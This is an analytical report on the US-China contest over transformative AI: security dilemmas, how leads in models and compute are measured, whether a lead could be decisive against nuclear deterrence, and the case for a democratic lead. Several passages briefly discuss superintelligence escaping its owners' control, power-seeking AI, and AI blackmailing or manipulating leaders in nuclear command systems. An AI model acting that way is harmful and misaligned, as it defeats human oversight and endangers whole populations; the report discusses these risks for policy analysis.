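# The balance of power between democracies and authoritarian states, and how it limits the governance of transformative technology

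## Balance of power and why it limits the governance of a powerful technology

The balance of power is the distribution of military, economic and technological strength among states. The term also refers to states' tendency to resist domination by any one of them. Both senses matter for governing a transformative technology, meaning one that could change economies and military power as much as industrialisation or nuclear weapons did. There is no world government to impose rules on such a technology, so states have to agree to them, and each state considers whether a rule would leave it weaker than its rivals.

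The technology now at issue is superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work, and the states that matter most are the United States and China. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a paper for the research institute RAND, that competing powers need a reasonably stable security order before anyone can build a society in which people live alongside such systems and keep meaningful agency. If they are right, a well-designed safety rule is of little use until rivals can accept it without endangering their security.

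### Balancing, the security dilemma and relative gains

States balance against a stronger power by building up their own forces or by allying with other states, as European states did against Napoleon. Very weak states sometimes join the stronger side instead. Balancing also fails fairly often. The kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great did not stop Rome, and the other Warring States of ancient China did not stop Qin from conquering them all. A state that pulls far ahead should therefore expect resistance, but its rivals cannot be sure they will succeed. When there are only two great powers, neither can find an ally of its own size, so each has to balance mainly through its own efforts.

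States that do not want conquest can still end up competing. John Herz named this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side with no authority above them seek power to be safe from one another. As one group gains power, its neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry.

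In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) used the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War as an example. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same fleet could cut off German trade and isolate German colonies. When Germany built a powerful navy of its own, the foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any closer to Berlin. Jervis agreed that the German navy was an anti-British weapon, but thought the British often overlooked how threatening their own navy had been.

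The security dilemma is milder when defence is easier than attack, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, the two are hard to tell apart. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could improve cybersecurity but is also a potent tool for breaking it. A rival that sees a new data centre being built cannot tell which use its owner intends.

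States can judge a deal by their absolute gains, meaning whether it leaves them better off than before, or by their relative gains, meaning whether they gain more than a rival. The Open University's course text *Relative gains* gives the example of China and the United States, which might each sacrifice economic growth if they looked only at who gained more. Realists, who put security and power first, think concern about relative gains is inherent in a world without a common authority, because a state's partner may later use its larger share against it. Joseph Grieco defended that view in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) against liberal institutionalists, who hold that international institutions can help states cooperate even without such an authority. The realist case is strongest with exactly two competitors, because when there are several, a state that rejects a good deal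 to keep one rival from gaining more may fall behind the rest.

A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis quotes, argued for building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a line, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum did not mention the possibility that neither would build, which is the one outcome that an agreement could have secured.

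### Two camps with uncertain borders

Writers on AI and world politics usually divide states into democracies and authoritarian states. The distinction matters because it affects how much states have to fear from each other. At worst, a state that trusts the wrong partner loses its sovereignty, and Jervis argues that this loss is easier to bear when the two states have compatible ideologies. A democracy therefore has more to fear from an authoritarian victor than from a democratic one. Authoritarian governments, in turn, may fear that political change abroad will encourage opponents at home. After the Napoleonic Wars, the Austrian statesman Metternich claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller neighbours for this reason. A government with this fear may see a democracy as dangerous even if the democracy has no plan to attack. The division also underlies the proposal that democracies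 should lead in AI and use that lead to set terms for everyone else.

It is hard to draw a clear line between democracies and authoritarian states. The best-known measurements come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project whose country experts score political systems every year. V-Dem defines an electoral democracy as having free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, and enough freedom of speech, media and association to make the elections a real contest. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that check the executive, and a rule of law that protects equal civil liberties. Using these definitions, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counted 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Autocracies had 74% of the world's population, and liberal democracies had 7%.

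Many regimes are mixed. Democracy Without Borders' summary of V-Dem's 2025 report counted 17 "grey zone" countries that experts could not place with confidence. Mexico, Kenya and Nigeria fell just on the democratic side, and Indonesia and Mongolia just on the autocratic side. V-Dem's 2026 report classifies India, Indonesia and Pakistan as autocracies. Reclassifying India alone would move well over a billion people from one camp to the other, so any claim about the democratic share of the world depends heavily on a few disputed judgements.

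A country can also become less democratic while a policy that relies on its being a democracy is still in force. In the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*, the liberal democracy score of the United States falls from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, on a scale from 0 to 1. That put the country 51st of 179, and Nord and colleagues no longer class it as a liberal democracy. The exact score is uncertain (the committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62), but the fall is the largest in American history since 1789. The electoral score fell less, from 0.84 to 0.74, but experts score some features of elections only in election years, which limits how far it could move. The committee also notes that most countries are about as democratic as they were in 2015. The American decline matters here because the United States is supposed to keep democracies in the lead.

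Regime type is also a poor guide to alliances. Saudi Arabia has one of the lowest scores in the V-Dem data and has been an American security partner for decades. India has long bought weapons from Russia while working with the United States, Japan and Australia on security, and it isn't tied to either side as a treaty ally would be. It seems better to treat how a government rules at home and whom it would side with in a crisis as separate facts. The logic of balancing would apply between two democracies or two dictatorships if they were serious rivals. Regime type changes how much each side dreads losing, and perhaps how far it believes the other's promises.

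The United States and China dominate the AI case because they lead the technology. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither can easily force the other to stop. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an American programme to acquire AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Yet Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing toward superintelligence, at least judging by its public statements and conduct, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the race narrative came almost entirely from actors linked to the United States. Washington has also been inconsistent, allowing some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China. The rivalry still carries risk, because if Beijing comes to believe that Washington is racing, it may feel that it has to race too, which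 is an example of the security dilemma. A 2020 survey found 72 research programmes in 37 countries aiming at general AI, although few of them could have competed at the frontier.

### The test that a rule has to pass

A state accepts a rule only if it expects to be at least as secure with the rule as without it, and its security depends partly on its strength relative to its rivals. A rule between two states must meet this condition for both. Benefits to the world as a whole help a rule gain acceptance only if they make both governments feel safer.

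Suppose state A leads state B by six months, meaning B would need six months to match what A can do today. A rule that freezes development on both sides would make A's lead permanent, so B, which hopes to catch up, refuses it. A expects to keep its lead, so it refuses a rule that pauses its own development until B catches up. The two states may refuse these rules even though either one would reduce a danger they share, such as the release of an AI system that nobody can control.

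The refusals depend on what each government expects to happen without a rule. If B expected to fall further behind, it might welcome a freeze that held the gap at six months. If both expected the gap to stay at six months, a freeze would reduce the danger without weakening either side's relative position. The deadlock arises because A expects to stay six months ahead while B expects to reach parity. At least one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement can last a long time. AI makes such disagreements likely because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, nobody can count it like planes or missiles, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong.

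Some simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much shared danger it would take to break the deadlock. Say that each government values the reduction in danger as highly as *s* months of lead:

- A expects a lead of six months, so it accepts any rule that leaves it at least 6 − *s* months ahead.
- B expects parity, so it accepts any rule that leaves it at most *s* months behind.

A freeze or a full catch-up then passes both tests only if *s* is at least six. A compromise that leaves A three months ahead passes if *s* is at least three, and below three no rule of this kind passes. If the governments value safety differently, a rule can pass only if their two values of *s* add up to at least six.

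This assumes that each month of lead is worth the same, which may be badly wrong. Some people expect superintelligence to bring a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large and lasting enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. If a three-month lead were enough for that, B would gain nothing from a compromise that left its rival with that lead.

### What could change the answer

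The size of the shared danger is the most obvious factor that could turn a refusal into an acceptance, and people disagree about it enormously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Believers in the dominance doctrine expect the first state to build superintelligence to keep control of it and overpower everyone else. For them, a month's lead is worth a great deal and *s* is small. Believers in the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of the system, in which case the winner of the race gets nothing and almost any workable limit is worth having. Believers in the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over much human work without letting one state overpower all the others or wiping anyone out, so both the prize and the danger are more ordinary. The groups overlap, and many experts hedge between them.

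The evidence does not settle which group is right. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, but the survey measures opinion, and power-seeking AI need not end in catastrophe. Even officials who accept that the danger is real may not hold back. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that governments would tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid lagging behind a rival.

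Some measures avoid the problem because they reduce the danger without much changing states' relative strength. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It lost little by doing so, since an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Rendall and colleagues similarly want states to share methods for keeping AI under control, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. States can agree to such sharing more easily than to a limit on development, but sharing alone does not slow a race.

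Compensation can also make a rule acceptable to the side that would lose by it. That side could receive a share of the economic benefits of AI or a concession in another dispute. Jervis discusses a 1970s proposal to guarantee white Rhodesians a fair price for their property if they emigrated. The guarantee would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have needed to rush out ahead of the others. Similarly, a state that knows it will be tolerably safe in second place has less reason to race for first. But wealth can pay for weapons, so a leading state that worries about relative gains will hesitate to enrich its rival. The rival will also want protection that the leading state cannot withdraw after growing stronger.

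Agreement also depends on trust that the other side will keep the rule. Governments cannot bind their successors, so even a sincere promise may not outlast a change of leader. Verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement, can make up for some of this lack of trust, though disputes over inspection and enforcement helped defeat the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Jervis puts most weight on how much a state would be harmed if it were cheated. A state that could survive a broken agreement can wait for clearer evidence, while one that could not has to act on the first ambiguous sign. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviets built the bomb first.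 The more abruptly AI can turn a small lead into a large one, the closer every government comes to the supporters' position.

Much depends on how much security or power a lead of a few months would give a state, and for how long. It also matters whether seeking a lead provokes rivals to attack, sabotage the leader's projects or race harder. If the technology is dangerous enough to call for restraint, another question is whether states can maintain that restraint while they remain rivals.

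## What a technology lead is, how large it is, and when it would be decisive

The United States and China are competing in several areas at once, and China is ahead in some of them. Writers on AI usually give a lead in months, as in the example of states A and B, six months apart, but a single figure combines all these areas into one gap.

### Four kinds of lead

A state can lead in model capability, if its AI systems can do more, or in compute, if it has more chips and computing capacity to train and run them. It can also lead in adoption, if its companies and public offices use AI better, or in military use, if its armed forces have turned AI into effective weapons, tactics and trained units.

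One kind of lead often helps with another, since compute helps to build better models and paying customers help to pay for compute. But it doesn't guarantee the others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American developer of the Claude models, ranks model capability as the most important front in the competition. The company still concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and security services, and by selling cheap AI abroad. (Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, so it has a commercial stake in how Washington reads these comparisons.)

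China's electricity supply is an example of an advantage that does not carry over to computing capacity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's vast build-out of power generation could help it narrow the gap. However, China has fewer good chips to power. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the capacity of the flagship AI site run by Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer. The site has an estimated 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world.

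Military use can diverge from the rest even further. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon points to Azerbaijan, which conquered Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it adopted drones early and used them well. Azerbaijan had bought many of them abroad. Fearon also notes that American forces in the Western Pacific are already badly exposed to Chinese missiles, and America's lead in AI models has not removed that problem.

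### How far behind the follower's models are

Most recent measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese and the strongest closed models are American, so this comparison is a rough proxy for comparing the two countries.

The latest figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level at the start of September, which put Kimi 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November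 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads by about three months among models that anyone can download.

The measured lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops, so its rise between November and December does not mean that Kimi got worse. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) recorded at the time that Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, and counting from that day would cut the lag at launch to 52 days. On another Artificial Analysis index, only one closed model then scored higher. "About three months" is a fair summary of the lag in early December, but a measurement six weeks earlier would have given less than two months.

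The gap also depends on the task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models using a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 the best open-weight model on that index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, the average gap since January 2026 was four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June. On narrow cyber tasks it performed about as well as a closed model from February, four months earlier, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from the previous November, seven months earlier.

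The measured gap also depends on test design. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months where the test questions were public, and eight to ten months where they were private. The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to the public tests. If so, scores on those tests understate the gap. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang estimates the American lead over China at six to nine months, which is closer to the private-test result.

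The largest omission in all these measurements is unreleased models. A government's position depends on the models its laboratories have, whether or not they sell them, and Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. OpenAI cancelled a release in September 2026 over safety concerns. If American labs are holding back more than Chinese ones, the public figures understate the American lead. But Anthropic thinks Chinese labs have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and a comparison of open-weight models would miss those and could overstate the American lead. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger, and neither government can be sure what the other's labs have.

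### How much more compute the leader has

The gap in compute looks far larger. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that projects Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply performance per chip by the number of chips and get a similar result, with Huawei producing roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

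These ratios compare the output of two companies, not the capacity of two countries. They leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which would widen the gap, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy or rent, which would narrow it. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, cites a South China Morning Post report that Chinese firms' remote use of foreign data centres is equivalent to about one million Nvidia H100 chips this year and could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

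Estimates for whole countries are therefore less extreme. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of seven to one. Wang also gives seven, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026) gives nine. Anthropic's headline figure for the American advantage, about 11 to 1, is a study's projection, not an estimate of the present ratio. It assumes that Washington tightens its restrictions on China's access to American compute, as Anthropic is asking it to do.

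National totals can also mislead, because several companies share the American total. Parrack estimates that one leading American lab's advantage over a Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to 1. If China pooled its chips in a single project and the United States did not, the gap between the two largest efforts could be smaller still.

### Why months mislead

A lead in months is the time the follower needs to catch up. How much more the leader can do in the meantime depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every *d* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's systems 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower's. A six-month lead therefore makes them twice as capable if capability doubles every six months, and eight times as capable if it doubles every two months.

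| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 6 months | Doubling every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 12 months | 2 times | 4 times | 64 times |
| 36 months | 8 times | 64 times | about 262,000 times |

By this measure, a six-month lead in a very fast period is worth as much as a three-year lead in a slow one. If the leader stays twice as capable as its rival while the time it takes capability to double falls from six months to two, its lead also shrinks from six months to two. A headline that China has "closed the gap" from six months to two could therefore describe a real gain for China or no gain.

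The same formula can convert a ratio into a lead in months. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity are doubling every nine months. If China's total compute grew at that pace from one ninth of the American level, it would need a little over three doublings, or about 28 months, to reach what the United States has now. This is why Parrack can describe the American lead as a few months in research and several years in compute. Both descriptions can be true, and a diplomat who considers only one of them will misjudge what the other side has to lose in a negotiation.

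The formula needs a quantity that actually doubles, such as the length of task a system can finish or the compute needed to reach a given result. Benchmark scores are unsuitable. Claude Fable 5.2's 368 on Raschka's index is 9% higher than Kimi's 337, but that does not mean it is 9% more capable. Usefulness can also jump at a threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used the model to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. A spy agency could gain more from getting such a model even a few weeks before its rivals than from a year's lead in a capability like translation.

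### Whether automated research makes small leads grow

Some people expect a small lead to compound, because AI that helps with AI research will speed up whoever has it first. An example with invented numbers shows what this would involve.

Suppose both states double their capability every six months and A is six months ahead, so A's systems are twice as capable as B's. A then reaches the level at which AI can do most of the research, and its doubling time falls to two months. By the time B reaches that level six months later, A has doubled three times and B once, so A's systems are eight times as capable. From then on both double every two months, so the ratio stays at eight while B remains six months behind.

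The lead's effect has quadrupled, though its length in months has not changed. The lead would also lengthen if A progressed faster than B does from the same starting point, and more compute might allow that. Anthropic argues that labs with more compute can run more experiments and so discover better algorithms, and that this feedback loop will strengthen as models do more of the research. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute might work only about 1.9 times as fast, because research is hard to split into parallel pieces. At that speed, the leader would still add nearly eleven months of its rival's progress to its lead every year.

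No such compounding has happened yet. Raschka found that several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were two to six months behind at launch, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer than most. AISI's estimate of the cyber gap has fallen from 6–10 months in earlier internal tests to 4–7 months. Something must be offsetting the American advantage in compute. Ideas spread, researchers change jobs, and Chinese labs train on the outputs of American models (distillation). Compute may also speed up progress less than Parrack supposes. This record is weaker evidence against future compounding, though, because the argument is that the effect becomes large once AI does most of the research. The ratio can also grow while the gap in months holds steady, as it does for A and B.

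Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages of such a loop may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. But if each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last, AI assistance could be a major factor in progress and still only maintain the current pace. The heavy use of coding agents therefore doesn't show whether the doubling time is falling, which is what outsiders would most like to know.

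Other evidence is just as hard to interpret. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than an earlier trend would have predicted. But Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own research and design work, it concluded that they could not yet automate its jobs. In a 2023 survey of researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues, more than half the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

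Setbacks can also shrink a leader's advantage. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If a lead is a few months long, one bad accident could erase much of it. So far there is decent evidence that AI speeds up parts of AI research, but little evidence that this is putting the leader too far ahead for rivals to catch up.

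### What would count as decisive

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) takes its definition of a decisive strategic advantage from forthcoming work by Coates. Under this definition, the leading state must be able to get its way by every kind of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The standard is so demanding that a state that could overwhelm every country lacking nuclear weapons would not meet it if it still had to fear a Russian or Chinese nuclear strike.

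Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence could bring a decisive military advantage, and that it might overcome even nuclear deterrence. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines a "virtual country" of 100 million geniuses in a data centre, with ten million each working on military strategy, weapons research, drone production and so on. He suggests that a nation facing this with AI three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

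The argument has force because nuclear deterrence rests partly on facts about engineering, such as how well a submarine can hide. A large enough research effort might change those facts, and the defender would not know which of them was about to change. But a three-year lead is several times larger than any current estimate of the gap in models. Its significance also depends on the pace of progress, since three years could be a factor of 8 or of 262,000 in the table above. The comparison between Marines and medieval swordsmen also leaves out the most important feature of the case, which is that a nuclear power, unlike a medieval army, could still destroy its enemy's home cities after losing a battle.

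Fearon makes the opposing case. He argues that nuclear weapons changed politics because a state can use them against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, and in an earlier age it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. Despite a huge advantage in wealth and forces, the United States has not even persuaded it to stop building more. To remove that security, AI would have to let a state destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used, or build a nearly perfect defence against them.

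### Whether nuclear deterrents would survive

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, missile launchers that move by road, aircraft that may already be in the air, and weapons hidden underground, all at nearly the same moment. Better sensors, and AI that combines their signals, would help, but almost every part of the strike would still have to succeed. Suppose a country has 50 separately hidden launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys all 50 only about 60% of the time. To be 95% sure of destroying them all, it would need a 99.9% chance against each.

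In reality the chances would not be independent, because a single breakthrough that made the oceans transparent could expose every submarine at once. This is the scenario that worries people most. But Fearon points out that nobody could rehearse such an attack, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate how likely it was to succeed. The defender can also add decoys and move its forces unpredictably. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of hostile navies.

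Missile defence looks even harder to perfect. An attacker can use missiles that change course unpredictably, or send large numbers of cheap decoys along with the real warheads. It can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia's worries about American missile defence seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. A desperate state might smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's territory in advance, using drug traffickers' routes. Even a defence that stopped every missile would leave a country exposed to weapons like these, and would give its enemies a strong reason to build them.

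The third route is to disable the systems through which leaders give orders to their nuclear forces. Governments can protect these systems by cutting them off from outside networks and using strong encryption with printed code tables. Fearon also thinks a successful cyberattack would probably have only a temporary effect, so the attacker would have to follow it quickly with a physical attack or the overthrow of the government. He admits he has no answer to the possibility that AI could brainwash or blackmail the people inside the system, including a country's leaders. Deterrence might then fail, although he thinks nuclear weapons would be far from the only worry in that case.

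Coates also considers it unlikely that sole possession of powerful AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest cite Winter-Levy and Lalwani (2025) to support the view that a state could reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a bearable level only if many demanding technical conditions held at once.

On present evidence the sceptics have the stronger case, because the defender needs only a few weapons to survive and so nearly every part of the attack has to work. But their case assumes that the defender has arranged its forces well, which is not true of a country with a small arsenal at a few known sites. It also assumes that the defender has time to respond as the attacker's methods improve, and very fast progress would take that time away. Much of it rests on an inability to imagine how a superintelligence would solve a problem, which is a poor guide to what one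 could do. Fearon's objections about testing and hardware are stronger than his objections about intelligence, because even a more intelligent attacker would need thousands of machines to work the first time.

A lead can also be valuable without being decisive. Fearon compares past wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins, and confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid the side with better forces. Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival much better than its interests abroad, because a threat to start a nuclear war over a small island is hard to believe. An early user of AI on the battlefield might therefore seize disputed territory, or stop a rival from doing so. This could matter most obviously in Taiwan, and countries with neither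 nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally would be much more exposed.

### From the laboratory to the battlefield

Even with a capable AI model, sinking a submarine requires somebody to build the sensors and weapons, buy them in quantity and train people or machines to use them. Fearon expects this to take a good deal of time, because each new weapon requires factories and thousands of small decisions by organisations whose members want different things.

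Slow procurement does not shorten a lead if both sides are equally slow. If each state needs three years to turn a discovery into a working force, a state that makes the discovery six months earlier will also have the force six months earlier. The leader's time alone with the new weapon is its lead in the laboratory plus the time the follower takes to field the weapon, minus the time the leader takes. If the leader is six months ahead but needs 36 months to field the weapon, a follower that needs 30 will finish at the same time. A follower with a strong manufacturing base could cancel a rival's lead in AI models this way. Slow procurement also gives the follower time to see what is coming and prepare a countermeasure, which may be much cheaper than the weapon.

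Anthropic expects much shorter delays, arguing that a government could take only weeks to field a new AI capability for finding vulnerabilities or directing drone swarms. This is plausible for cyberattacks, since the weapon is itself software, and it may also be true for drones already in service. It is much less plausible for a worldwide network of undersea sensors or a missile shield. So the capabilities a government could field before a lead of a few months ran out are mostly those least able to remove a nuclear deterrent on their own, though attacks on command systems are a worrying exception.

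Espionage could end a lead much faster than competition. Parrack calls the American lead functionally illusory if China can copy most of it overnight by stealing model weights or research secrets, and notes that the leading labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. Theft would not erase a lead in compute, however. A thief with one ninth of the compute could run only about one ninth as many copies of the stolen model, so the victim would still have far more AI at work in its economy and armed forces. Ordinary diffusion also erodes a lead, but more slowly, as rivals learn what is possible and release comparable models a few months later.

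An advantage must last to be decisive, and all this makes that requirement especially hard to meet. A leader only a few months ahead could not simply wait for its superiority to become permanent. It would have to use those months to stop its rivals from catching up, and if the rivals had nuclear weapons, it would have to rely on methods it had never been able to test against those rivals.

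## The argument that democracies should hold the lead

Many people in the American AI industry argue that if some state is going to lead in superintelligence, it should be a democracy. The idea is older than today's AI. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler predicted that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would concentrate great power in a "leading force". He thought the cooperating democracies, which were ahead at the time, could keep their lead. States had needed people because power rested on human labour, and Drexler feared that a totalitarian state that no longer needed workers might get rid of them.

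Three essays applied the argument to AI in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, called for an alliance of democracies with a "healthy lead". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in the *Washington Post* that either the United States and its allies would build the technology and spread its benefits, or authoritarian governments would use it to expand their power. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep key resources from its adversaries. It would use military superiority as a threat and access to AI's benefits as a reward, until even its worst adversaries preferred to stop competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

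In May 2026 Anthropic set out a policy programme for Washington based on this argument, and a month later Amodei proposed an international coalition to carry it out. OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how democracies should keep the lead. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch*, Altman wants to get American AI to allied countries before AI from authoritarian states reaches them, while Amodei wants to keep the most powerful chips scarce.

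The shared argument has five premises:

1. Only a few states will reach the technology first.
2. Those states will shape the rules for it and the military balance.
3. Democracies would use this power better, because they have checks on their rulers and because AI would free authoritarian rulers from their dependence on human enforcers.
4. Democracies can win a lead and keep it.
5. A lead would bring rivals to accept better terms.

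The fourth premise depends largely on whether export controls work. The others raise different questions.

### Who gets there first, and what they gain

Few states are likely to build the best models. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute, and Anthropic notes that China is the only other country with well-funded labs trying to reach the frontier. Many more states will be able to use models nearly as good, because the best downloadable ones are only months behind. Amodei adds in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that some less democratic countries host large data centres, which their governments could seize to run frontier AI they could not have built.

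The premise also assumes that somebody will build superintelligence soon, whatever governments decide. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* criticises the industry for making AI's present course look inevitable. If governments could jointly stop or delay the technology, they would not have to choose between a democratic lead and an authoritarian one.

Aschenbrenner thinks the nuclear case shows that the first state to develop a technology can also write the rules for it. The United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for promises not to build weapons, and backed the arrangement with military power. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty dates from 1968, when five states had tested nuclear weapons and Washington and Moscow both wanted to stop others from joining them. This is better evidence that leading states can set rules together than that the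 first one can set them alone. A follower can also influence rules by selling its products widely. Anthropic itself fears that cheap, "good enough" Chinese data centres would give Beijing influence over the markets that depend on them.

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 to illustrate how a technological lead could affect the military balance. An American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years defeated Iraq's army, the fourth largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten years of progress per year, a lead of two or three years would reproduce the Gulf War gap. A lead of six to nine months, which Dan Wang estimates is the lead today, would be worth five to seven and a half years, and only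 if the leader could field new weapons as fast as it invented them. The Gulf War is also an imperfect comparison for a conflict between nuclear powers, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

Amodei, however, points out a gap in nuclear deterrence. A state might take over another through AI surveillance and propaganda alone, without any clear moment at which a nuclear response would make sense. Hidden submarines would not prevent such a takeover, though nobody has shown that AI propaganda can achieve one.

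### If the winner loses control

The physicist Max Tegmark doubts that the winner would gain any power. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he calls the entente a suicide race. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but he argues that both sides would lose this race if either finished it, because engineers are closer to building human-level AI than to knowing how to control it. He also argues that most safety training teaches a model not to say harmful things rather than giving it harmless goals. He adds that if the West races, China almost certainly will too, and both will cut corners.

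Tegmark proposes that each country develop "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and use for specific purposes, and approve more powerful systems only after their makers give quantitative safety guarantees, as jet engine makers must. He thinks the United States and China would adopt such standards out of self-interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and would then press everyone else to follow. This works if both governments believe that an uncontrolled system would ruin its owner. If one of them thinks it has solved the problem of control, or that the danger is small, it has a self-interested reason not to adopt the standards.

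The two sides have moved closer since 2024. Amodei now wants governments to test frontier models for risks, including loss of control, before release and to block those that fail. Tegmark would restrict the development of potentially uncontrollable AI as well as its release. The difference matters in a race because a lab can lose control of a model before releasing it.

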